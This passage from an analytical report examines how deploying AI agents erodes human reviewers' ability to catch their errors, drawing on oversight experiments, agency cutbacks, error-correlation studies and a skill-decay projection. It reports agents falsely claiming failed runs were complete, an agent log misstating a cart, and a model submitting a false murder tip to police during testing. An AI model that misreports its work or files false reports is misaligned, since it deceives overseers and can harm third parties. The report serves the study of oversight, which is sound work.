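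Errors are also harder to catch in long tasks, because later steps can build on an early mistake. If an agent misreads a date and then completes twenty more steps correctly using the wrong date, each of those steps looks fine. Organisations have often dealt with this by limiting the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. People were also the main evaluators of results in 74% of the systems, so it matters a great deal how well they can evaluate them.

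### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch errors that the researchers already know about, which most of the studies of government and industry could not do. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

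In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results, or 39%. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each, so one more fix would have raised either group's rate by seven or eight percentage points. It is still believable that more advanced programmers fix more of these defects, but even the advanced group left more than four in ten unfixed.

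In this experiment, people who knew programming did better, but people who often handed work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. This matters for an organisation that hopes to replace specialists with staff who are good at using AI.

The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
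| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without following this sequence.)

Almost everyone checked something, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. Most people who found the right evidence understood it and fixed the problem. The airline pilots with faulty instruments had nearly the opposite difficulty, since they almost always noticed that something was wrong but then struggled to deal with it. When an altimeter is faulty, other instruments in the cockpit give conflicting readings, but a silent defect in code stays hidden until someone thinks of the right test, which requires knowing what tends to go wrong.

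In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix the silent defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. So an organisation can't find its weak reviewers by asking them how sure they are.

Feedback seemed to help. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant described realising that the tasks might contain traps. But an office can give this kind of feedback only if someone else already knows which outputs were wrong. A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

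These were also short tasks with planted errors. People fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so the overall rate would have been quite different with other defects. Two thirds of the tasks contained an error, which is far more than a person would expect from a good agent. If real errors are rarer, people will probably be less alert to them. But a programmer who knows the system well and whose job is at stake might check more carefully than a laboratory volunteer.

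### Reading the agent's own account

A sensible response is to make the agent's work easier to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. The system describes each action as the agent takes it, shows screenshots, and lets users edit the plan or take over the browser.

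Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, first used the existing display while running three tasks at once. Agent and person together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. Having a person in charge did not make the answers reliable, even for errands. Because these figures cover only the combined results, they don't measure what share of the agent's mistakes people caught.

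In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The participant could have found the mistake by looking at the cart.

The researchers then tested three other ways to summarise the agent's work, and used what they learned to build a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with this display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display. Each study had only 12 participants, which could be too few to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

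During the trials, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An agent can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so reviewers can't rely on sloppy writing as a warning sign, as they often could with reports from trainees who didn't understand the job.

People are not especially good at checking other people's work either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal read a manuscript containing eight deliberate weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none. A fair comparison between agents and the past has to include the errors that experts missed. Part of the problem is that checking is hard, and organisations have mostly got by because the people doing the original work were careful.

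### When people catch what agents miss

A person who catches few errors may still be useful. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a team of AI agents and a human through three real experiments at an X-ray facility. The human caught 12% of the errors made by one group of agents in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These figures aren't comparable to the programmers' hit rate, because agents also caught errors, including their own, and may have fixed many before the human could.

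The human often spotted problems that required scientific judgement, particularly by looking at graphs of the results, while the agents diagnosed problems by reading code and logs. The human almost never made the repair. Someone who can see that a graph is physically implausible may be worth keeping even if they catch only one error in eight. This kind of knowledge takes years to acquire, and counting corrections understates its value.

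### Checking takes time

An understaffed office has fewer experts, and those who remain have less time for each case. None of these experiments tested how workload affects the catch rate, but the programming study gives some idea of how much time it takes to catch and fix an error. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time was spent making the repair rather than checking.

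A reviewer who spends 10.8 minutes on each piece of work can check about 44 in an eight-hour day. If half the office leaves and the volume stays the same, each remaining reviewer has to check 88, with less than five and a half minutes for each. That is slightly less than the programmers spent when they missed the defect. Real reviews differ from these tasks, and nobody works for eight hours without a break, but an office can go from checking work carefully to approving it without a careful check in this way, even if nobody decides to lower the standard.

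The agent's quality affects this workload in ways that its overall accuracy may not show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. A manager comparing only their accuracy would probably have expected the two systems to need about the same number of staff.

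### "Untenable" at the Agriculture Department

On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at USDA, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department lacked the staff resources and contract support after the cutbacks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us".

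Rojas wanted each agent to have a minimal role and minimal privileges, so that it could reach only what it needed. An agency would let agents run without a person only if it had a good framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a well-designed buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. It would also monitor its networks and tools continuously under "zero trust", a security approach that verifies every request, even those from inside the network. Rojas said that officials were still working out much of this, that vendors would have to do better, and that the country needed rules for AI.

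These are good precautions against an agent that damages a system or leaks data, but they do much less about one that stays within its permissions and gets the work wrong. An agent allowed to draft grant decisions can draft a bad one without any unusual network traffic. To catch it, somebody would have to read the decision and know enough about the programme to object. Having the agent report back doesn't solve this, as the pizza order showed.

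Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and supported keeping humans in the loop. Phogat compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for what happens. That's a fair point, but it doesn't answer Rojas's objection, because an agency can make an official responsible for an AI agent's decisions without giving that official enough time to check them.

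The other speakers mostly talked about governance. An official from the National Institutes of Health described building the infrastructure for policies and controls before AI use grew too large to manage, and one from the Library of Congress said that governance had to be active. Bill Watkins of NNSA said the agency used continuous monitoring and allowed only specific models so that staff could trust the output. Limiting the models makes it easier for staff to learn how each one fails, if they have time to study them.

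Rojas gave the shortage of people as a reason to drop the human check. He was speaking at a conference, not announcing department policy, and his remarks don't establish how many of USDA's AI agents already work unchecked. In the Phoenix and MiDAS cases, the staff cuts and the automation were parts of the same plan. At USDA the cuts came first, and the agents may arrive in offices that have already lost the people who would have supervised them.

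### How much lost capacity can AI replace?

Gray Barrett, a State Department official at the same conference, estimated that the department's chatbot saved people about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. Government Executive's *Federal workforce trauma is creating a stumbling block for AI adoption*, a commentary, cites a Pew Research Center figure of nearly 238,000 for the net fall in the federal workforce in 2025, which is about 10%. If every remaining federal employee saved two hours a week, the time saved would make up for a little under half of that fall. The two-hour estimate is the department's own and covers one chatbot, and more capable agents might save far more. But time saved by a budget analyst doesn't replace a nuclear engineer's knowledge.

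Agencies may also find it harder to introduce AI well after traumatic cuts. The Government Executive commentary argues that demoralised staff are less willing to support it. It cites a survey of 11,083 federal employees that found large falls in engagement, and separate reports of workers who pretended to use AI tools to satisfy their employers. Those reports came from job review sites and social media and weren't specifically about government. The survey didn't test whether low morale made staff worse at checking AI's work, though it might.

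### Companies that brought people back

Some private companies have already cut staff for AI and then changed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. It planned to use flexible remote workers, who would restore capacity but would not necessarily be the people who had left.

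Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more quickly. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system that it believed had reduced calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant, and offered to let the employees stay.

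Customers helped both companies notice the problem, because they can tell when nobody answers the phone or the answer is useless. The bank's employees could also see the queue of calls. The bank changed its mind soon enough to keep experienced people, much as NNSA did when it withdrew its dismissals within a day. A company that uses agents for work its customers can't judge, such as checking contracts for hidden liabilities, might not learn of mistakes until long after its specialists have found other jobs.

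These reversals don't show that cutting staff for AI usually fails. Companies happy with the results have little reason to rehire, so they are less likely to appear among these cases, and customer service software has improved since 2025. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, notes that Amazon's chief executive expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce, and that Salesforce said AI had reduced some of its hiring needs. A company that only hires less may never have to ask anyone to come back.

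### A false tip about a murder

Even a company that builds AI agents can be slow to notice what its agents do. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's message, which mentions "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic pointed out that the page contained no description of a suspect.

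Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). On those dates, the company took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip either. When they searched their records after Anthropic contacted them, they found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

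Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the tip, but only because a spam filter stopped the message. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a real investigation or given a family false hope.

Anthropic hadn't lost its experts, so the case is not evidence of deskilling. Its staff presumably would have recognised the tip as a serious mistake immediately if they had read it, but an automated test had produced it and apparently nobody read the relevant log for ten weeks. An agency with fewer people than Anthropic and less knowledge of the model could easily take longer to find such a mistake.

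The instructions also illustrate relational tacit knowledge. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Few employers would think to tell a new employee not to pose as a murder witness, because people already know not to. An organisation that gives an agent a job has to work out which of these unspoken rules to write down, and it may discover some only from the agent's mistakes. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

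### Papers that predict a loss of skill

Several papers from 2026 warn that working with AI agents will erode people's ability to oversee them. The papers help explain how this could happen but contain little new evidence that it has.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola et al., 2026) comes closest to quantifying the danger. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o-mini to generate 8,356 scenarios of what might go wrong if agents took part in 2,078 job tasks. About 31% involved an agent's mistaken actions, and 21% involved "capability erosion", which includes the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent. Capability erosion appeared mostly in scenarios where the agent assisted a worker rather than doing the whole task.

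The 21% is the share of imagined scenarios that fell into one category, not the chance that workers will lose their skills. It partly reflects what the researchers asked the model to consider. They asked 45 workers to rate 450 of the scenarios from their own occupations, and the average plausibility score was 4.03 out of 5. These ratings are some evidence, because the workers know their jobs, but a plausible event can still be rare, and the ratings don't show how long it would take. The researchers also added 233 real incidents and failures when they built their final list of categories, but these made up less than 3% of the total.

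Rohde argues from earlier studies that AI can hide a loss of ability. Managers see plausible output, conclude that they need fewer skilled people and hire less, while the remaining staff gradually lose the knowledge to check the output. Part of the evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about productivity now. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant, since a manager who relied on their impressions would have cut staff because of a speedup that hadn't happened.

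*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) is also based on existing research. It lists capability erosion as one of six groups of risks and describes how the groups might reinforce one another. For example, detailed explanations meant to help a doctor judge an AI's advice can overload the doctor, who then accepts the advice without thinking it through. Mitchell and colleagues suggest another feedback loop, in which developers use people's responses to train later models. If tired overseers approve bad work, developers could end up training the next agent to treat that work as good.

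None of these papers measures how quickly people in a working institution lose the ability to catch an agent's mistakes. The programming experiment measured that ability once, in people with different levels of skill. To estimate a rate of loss, researchers would have to test the same people again after months of leaving the work to an agent, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

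## What does the evidence predict for fast AI agent deployment?

Until someone runs that study, forecasts for AI agents have to be based on rates of knowledge loss in other settings, such as ambulance services and a federal agency's move to Kansas City. Some of what happened there should apply to an office that adopts agents quickly, and some probably won't.

### What carries over

An employer that lays off half its reviewers when it deploys AI agents loses their experience about as abruptly as ERS and NIFA did when they relocated. Many employers may instead hire fewer people, as Rohde expects. Their veterans would leave one at a time, so the relocations are a poor guide to how fast those employers would lose experience.

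The loss will be at least as hard to see in output figures as it was at ERS, partly because an agent also reports on its own progress. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of ten models running in Claude Code, a coding tool, in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. The figure leaves out successful runs, so it doesn't show what share of all such messages are false. But an office that counted finished tasks from the messages would have recorded most of its failures as successes.

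The supply of trainees could also break down as agents take over beginners' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". It also describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior staff turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. The paper is a theoretical model and doesn't measure how fast either happens. FEMA's hiring freeze had a similar effect on trainees, but an agency can lift a freeze, and it's harder to see who would pay beginners to do work that an agent does for less.

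### What may not carry over

In the government cases, most of the damage came from people leaving. With AI agents, everyone may stay but stop doing the work, as AccComp's accountants did. Institutions would then lose knowledge through skill decay, which is slower than losing it through departures.

Agents also leave much better records than people do. David and Brachet argue that poor records worsen both kinds of forgetting, because the people who stay can't use them to refresh their memories and newcomers can't learn from them. A complete log of an agent's work might therefore slow both.

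Agents change so fast that much of what people learn about them soon stops being useful. David and Brachet point out that new technology makes turnover less harmful, because the experience that leavers take with them was losing its value anyway. For example, an organization loses little when a reviewer who knew every quirk of last year's model leaves.

This applies less to knowledge of the work itself. A new model doesn't change tax law or what a good grant proposal looks like. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants with more programming skill fixed more silent defects, but those with more experience with AI agents didn't. So reviewers may have the least need for the knowledge that becomes obsolete fastest.

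### Forty reviewers over three years

A projection can show how these differences might play out. Take a team of 40 people who check an agent's output and also handle some cases themselves. At the start, their practice exactly balances their forgetting, so their experience is steady. The projection compares three teams:

- **Replaced:** half the people leave on one day and beginners take their places. Everyone practises as much as before.
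- **Idle:** all 40 stay, but agents do most of the work.
- **Halved and idle:** half leave, nobody replaces them, and agents do most of the work.

The retention rates come from David and Brachet's ambulance crews and the hit rates from Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experience that stayers keep each quarter (λ) | 0.771 | Measured, ambulance crews |
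| Leavers' experience that the team keeps each quarter (γ) | 0.369 | Measured, ambulance crews |
| Value of a newcomer's first quarter of work (μ) | 1 | Assumed; the measured 1.34 is too imprecise to use |
| Practice per person once agents do most of the work | 20% of before | Assumed |
| Hit rate with full experience | 57% | Measured, seven advanced programmers |
| Hit rate with no experience | 17% | Measured, six beginners |
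| Hit rate in between | Rises in a straight line | Assumed |
| Outputs each person can check | 1,000 a quarter | Assumed |
| Agent's output at the start | 40,000 a quarter | Assumed |
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 2% | Assumed |

For the idle team, the share of experience left after n quarters is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.771ⁿ, which is 48% after a year (four quarters). For the replaced team, the 20 stayers always supply 50% of the original experience. After a year, the leavers' share has fallen from 50% to 1% and the beginners have built up 32%, for a total of 83%.

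| Team | Experience per person after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Hit rate after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 83% | 94% | 98% | 56% |
| Idle | 48% | 30% | 24% | 26% |
| Halved and idle | 50% | 30% | 24% | 26% |

The replaced team has its worst quarter about six months after the resignations, when its experience is at 77%, and then recovers. The idle team loses less in the first quarter but keeps declining, and it won't recover for as long as agents do most of the work. An office can therefore lose more when everyone stays but stops practicing than when half the staff are replaced. Turnover did about twice as much damage as skill decay among the paramedics, but those who stayed were still going out on calls.

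#### How much the assumptions matter

μ is the least certain of the measured parameters, but it doesn't matter much. If newcomers' first quarter of work taught the replaced team nothing (μ = 0), the team's experience after one quarter would be 68% instead of 80%. If that work counted triple, it would be 103%. After three years, the range is only 97% to 99%. μ doesn't affect the other two teams, because they hire nobody.

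The amount of practice matters far more, and nobody has measured it for people who work with agents. After three years, the idle team would have 52% of its experience and a hit rate of 38% if it kept half its practice, compared with 4% and 19% if it had no practice. In the halved team, the 20 people who stay might share the remaining manual work, so each would get more practice than is assumed in the table.

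The ambulance rates also imply quick recovery. In this model, people who forget quickly also return quickly to their usual level, because that level depends mostly on recent experience. Recovery can't be that quick in jobs like those at Hanford, which take years to learn. If people kept 95% of their experience each quarter, the replaced team would have recovered to only 73% of its usual level after three years, and the idle team to 63%.

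The least certain step in this estimate is the one from experience to hit rate. Losing three quarters of their useful experience would slow paramedics by only about 5%. If reviewers' hit rate fell by the same proportion, the idle team's would drop from 57% to about 54%, and there would be little to worry about. The programmers' results suggest a much steeper fall, but they compare different people, and a lapsed expert is probably better than a beginner. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and these figures come from such tasks too.

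#### When the agent produces more

So far the agent's output has stayed the same. Suppose instead that it doubles every year, reaching 320,000 outputs a quarter after three years. Each person can still check only 1,000 of them, picked at random. The table shows how many errors would then get past the team each quarter, and how many would get past a team that had lost no experience.

| Team after 3 years | 40,000 outputs | 80,000 outputs | 320,000 outputs | 320,000 outputs, 0.25% wrong |
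|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 340 | 1,140 | 5,940 | 740 |
| Replaced | 350 | 1,150 | 5,950 | 740 |
| Idle | 590 | 1,390 | 6,190 | 770 |
| Halved and idle | 690 | 1,490 | 6,290 | 790 |

At the original volume, the team that has lost half its skill misses twice as many errors as the team that has lost none. At eight times the volume, skill makes hardly any difference because the team reviews only one eighth of the work. Even if the agent became eight times as accurate, more than twice as many errors would get through as at the start. More staff would help, but even at 29.6%, the lower of the two review rates in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 320,000 outputs would need about 95 reviewers.

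In practice, people wouldn't choose which outputs to check at random. An experienced reviewer has some idea of where the agent is likely to go wrong, so the table probably understates the value of experience. The table also omits the error rate each team reports. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the team with no loss finds errors in 1.1% of the outputs it checks and the idle team in 0.5%, so the agent's error rate looks roughly half as high to the idle team.

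### The case for letting AI do the checking

These figures are also a good argument for AI checkers. Suppose a checker reads all 320,000 outputs and flags only half of the errors. If people correct every error it flags, 3,200 errors get through, compared with 5,940 when the fully experienced team works alone. If the checker also wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs, people have about 18,900 flags to review. Forty people could review that many, and 20 could just about manage it, but they might not be able to tell the real errors from the false alarms.

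An AI checker doesn't have to be brilliant to outperform the people it replaces. The advanced programmers missed more than four in ten silent defects, and the medical-journal reviewers found two of eight weaknesses. A checker that did better than that, and didn't get worse over long sessions, would make some loss of human skill tolerable.

Agents already catch many errors in real work. In the experiments that *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* describes, the lead agent alone caught 41% to 48% of the corrected errors. Some of these were the scientist's own, including a value that was off by a factor of ten.

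For some work, a program can verify a result without anyone judging the steps. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms by fixed rules. Mathematicians can therefore rely on an AI-written proof that is too long for anyone to read. They still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. In work like this, an office could lose the ability to follow the agent's reasoning and still know that its answers were correct.

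### An agent that remembers

AI could also preserve what departing staff knew. In the X-ray experiments, an auditing agent used the complete message logs to trace who introduced, caught and fixed each error. Two models from another developer rechecked samples of these histories and confirmed 79% to 94%, while a human annotator confirmed 62% to 86%. Few offices could reconstruct a decision their staff made months ago nearly as accurately.

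An agent that has read all the files can also answer questions about them, so it comes closer than any manual to having what Naur called a theory of a program. Group B might have proposed fewer destructive changes if it could have asked such an agent about each patch.

In the projection, a memory like this could at most cancel the effect of people leaving, so that γ equalled λ. The replaced team would then be back to about 100% of its experience after one year instead of 83%. By the third year the benefit would be only two percentage points, because the beginners would have caught up anyway. The idle team would gain nothing from a better record of leavers' knowledge, since nobody left. Reading about cases might help its members remember what they know, but it is a weak substitute for working on them.

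The record also has to contain the reasons for decisions. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams* cites earlier work on microscopes in which researchers couldn't fully recover those reasons from the instrument's traces. An agent's log records reasons well for work that agents did. But it won't include why the office adopted a rule in 2009, or an impurity that nobody at Y-12 knew was important.

Frimpong also notes that organisations often enter an AI system's classifications and risk scores into their records as if they were facts, and that these entries remain after the system has gone. An agent that later consulted those records could repeat an old mistake and cite the file as evidence. Frimpong's argument is conceptual and gives no estimate of how often this happens, but it suggests that someone should be able to remember which entries a machine wrote.

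### Errors that agent and checker share

A second checker is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much this matters. If two checkers wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the weaker checker makes every mistake the better one makes, 5% get past both, the same as with the better checker alone.

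Real models fall in between. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their answers, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. At that correlation and the error rates above, two checkers would both accept about 2.1% of false claims. That is four times the rate for independent checkers, but the weaker checker would still catch more than half of the better one's mistakes.

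Pairing models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but it helped less than one might hope. The researchers also used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. The share would be much lower for a good agent's output, which contains far fewer false statements than these tests did.

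Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges is equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In the main test φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

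Human annotators also share errors, but less often: their corresponding figure was 5.8 votes. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the majority of human annotators also defined the right answer.

Better models may not fix this by themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An office would still be better off with more accurate models because they made fewer errors, but the remaining errors would be the ones a second model was least likely to catch.

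A person can be useful here without being more accurate than the models, because a person looks at different things. In the X-ray work, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had no effect, so checking it again wouldn't have revealed the problem.

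Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to find shared errors without an expert. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is larger or smaller than seventy-two. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right, so someone has to know the answer.

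### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Most work in government offices can't be verified automatically the way a mathematical proof can. A program can confirm that a grant payment adds up, but it can't confirm in the same way that the project deserved the money. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society. If so, few offices will hand over work as fast as the projection assumes, which is 80% overnight.

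Their evidence for the gap includes a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budgets.

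The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Nobody intervened, even though the AI system had noticed much of what was wrong, and roughly the same thing happened in Indiana.

Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the drafts, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan worked on the study, so it isn't independent support for their essay. Developers have since released stronger models. The gap might close, or people might find ways to make more open-ended work checkable by a program.

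Until then, the danger is greatest in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where agents can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to verify it. When an office loses its experts, verification becomes more expensive and more of its work falls into that zone. AI checkers move some of that work back out, as long as somebody can tell how often the checkers are wrong.

### Four predictions

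The evidence supports some forecasts that could turn out to be wrong:

1. By the end of 2027, nine leading models from at least five developers will still be worth fewer than four independent votes on Kohli's tests. A figure of four or more on at least two of the three datasets would refute this.

2. By the end of 2027, AI checkers will catch more planted errors than experienced staff in code with a complete written specification, but fewer in open-ended work such as assessing grant proposals. A blind trial in which they did at least as well as the staff on both would refute this. Given how fast AI is improving, this is the prediction most likely to fail.

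3. By the end of 2028, a study will show that people who left most of a job to agents for at least six months catch fewer known errors than colleagues who kept doing the work, by five percentage points or more. A study of at least 200 people that ruled out a gap of that size would refute this. If nobody runs one, the prediction stays untested.

4. By the end of 2029, teams that replaced half their reviewers but kept everyone practising will have regained 90% of their old hit rate within two years, while teams whose members all stayed but stopped practising will have fallen below 90% of theirs. It would be refuted if most of the teams that stopped practising were still above that level after two years, or if most of the teams that kept practising were still below it.

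## What slows the loss?

In the projection for an office that adopts AI agents, the idle team's hit rate depended heavily on how much practice its members kept. The most direct remedy is for people to keep doing some of the work themselves. Others are to keep departing staff's knowledge in the office longer, or to bring in people who can acquire it.

### Practice without the machine

Airlines have tried to preserve skills through manual practice for longer than most institutions. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that constant use of automation does not maintain manual flying skills, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. This advice was not binding, and in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. A binding rule requires pilots to make three take-offs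 and landings every 90 days, but these take only a few minutes of each flight.

The advice may also target the wrong skill, since the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with flying by hand. An office that had its reviewers process a few easy cases by hand each week would probably make the same mistake, because easy cases give little practice in diagnosis.

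Practice also takes staff time. If 40 reviewers each spend one day in ten working without the agent, the office gives up the work of four people. In the projection, raising the idle team's practice from 20% to 30% of its old level would raise its hit rate after three years from 26% to only 30%. Practising on hard cases chosen for training might help more in the same time.

### Planted errors

Airport baggage screeners rarely see the items they search for. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

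Many airports use software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots one presses a button and learns that it was a test. The software gives supervisors a hit rate, and screeners get practice and immediate feedback. An office could do the same by inserting known errors into an agent's output, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them.

A hundred planted errors are enough to measure a team's hit rate to within about ten percentage points, and they make up only 0.25% of the 40,000 outputs the projected team checks each quarter. That precision would reveal the idle team's fall from 57% to 36% in the first year. Measuring each reviewer as precisely every quarter would take 4,000 planted errors, or a tenth of everything the team reads.

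Planting errors measures skill loss from any cause, and the feedback may slow that loss, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent defects after seeing their results. But it tests only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. In 2015, after years of being tested with planted images, American airport screeners reportedly failed to stop undercover testers in 67 of 70 attempts. Some testers hid items on their bodies, where a bag X-ray would not show them. Offices also need experts to write convincing errors, so they should collect examples before those experts leave.

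### Overlapping, staggering and recalling staff

When an organisation runs its old and new systems side by side, someone has to diagnose each disagreement between them, and newcomers can learn from these cases while the veterans are still there. Running both also shows whether the new system works before anyone depends on it. Gartner recommended parallel running for Canada's Phoenix payroll system, and the American tax agency in effect did it by accepting both paper and electronic returns. The main cost is two systems and two sets of staff.

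Hiring replacements early preserves more experience than staggering departures, but it costs more. In the projection, the team that replaced half its members in one day fell to 77% of its usual experience. If the same people left in five equal groups over a year, the low point would be 81%. If they all left on one day but their replacements had started six months earlier, with enough work for everyone, it would be 89%. For a team of 40, that overlap would cost ten annual salaries. Staggering also lets managers cancel the remaining departures if they see trouble after the first group leaves.

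Keeping a list of former staff who are willing to return costs almost nothing, but NNSA's quick recall of its dismissed employees suggests that such a list works best soon after people leave. An office that relies on one should probably pay the people on it for a few days' work each year to keep them in practice.

### Hiring beginners and writing things down

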